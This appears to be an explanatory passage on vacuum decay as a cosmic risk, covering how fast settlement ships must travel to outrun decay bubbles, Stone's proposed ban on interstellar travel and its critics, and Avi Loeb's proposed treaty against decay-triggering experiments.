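Ships slower than light can stay ahead of a vacuum decay if triggering one takes long enough. If a galaxy needs a time T after settlement to trigger a decay, the settlement frontier stays ahead when the ships' speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is above exp(−T/T₀), where T₀ is about 16.5 billion years. The minimum speed is 94 percent of the speed of light for a delay of a billion years, 99.994 percent for a million years, and 99.9994 percent for 100,000 years. A galaxy like ours is about 100,000 light years across, so settling one would take at least 100,000 years, but a single group could build a machine to trigger a decay well before the rest of the galaxy was settled.

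The model counts a galaxy as lost even if people live there for ten billion years before a bubble arrives, so it overstates how much of the future's value would disappear. It also assumes that triggers are independent, as the formula for many actors does.

### Proposals to restrict settlement

*Destroying the universe* concludes that if somebody could trigger vacuum decay, letting everyone settle space without controls would be unwise, since one advanced group could destroy most of what the others had. Stone goes further and calls for a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern a galaxy. In his view, the governing system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would need to know every route to a galactic disaster, observe anyone who might be following one, have the power to stop them, and deal with any new alien civilization.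 Stone admits that some of these requirements "basically describe God", and that the system sounds authoritarian.

A temporary ban would sacrifice little of the reachable volume, only about one part in five million for a thousand-year pause. The ban could be imperfect at first, because Stone expects faster ships to overtake any slow early mission. But the formula for many actors applies to the ban too, since one group that escaped and could not be caught might be enough to defeat it. If others are going to trigger decays anyway, then under the survival model it is better to leave early and travel fast, which is the opposite of what Stone recommends.

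Critics also think Stone exaggerates the danger. One reply argues that most of the disasters on his list either can be defended against or depend on doubtful physics. Nobody knows of a defence against vacuum decay, so only the second criticism applies to it. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's similar warnings, argues there is a real risk that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Staying on one planet is also dangerous, because a single asteroid or war could end the whole civilization.

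A ban on human settlement would not constrain aliens. Stone says that if they exist at the same time as us, "there is no long-term future", because we could not control what they do. In Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Avi Loeb proposes a "Planck Collider Treaty" with them, modelled on the 1963 treaty that limited nuclear tests. It would forbid experiments that might start a decay. He thinks the treaty is urgent only in the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours, because the expansion of the universe will eventually put all other galaxies out of reach.

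That protection will not begin for more than a hundred billion years, and until then bubbles from much more distant galaxies could still reach us. Even with Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light years away, exchanging a treaty proposal and a reply would take five million years, and we do not know of any civilization there.
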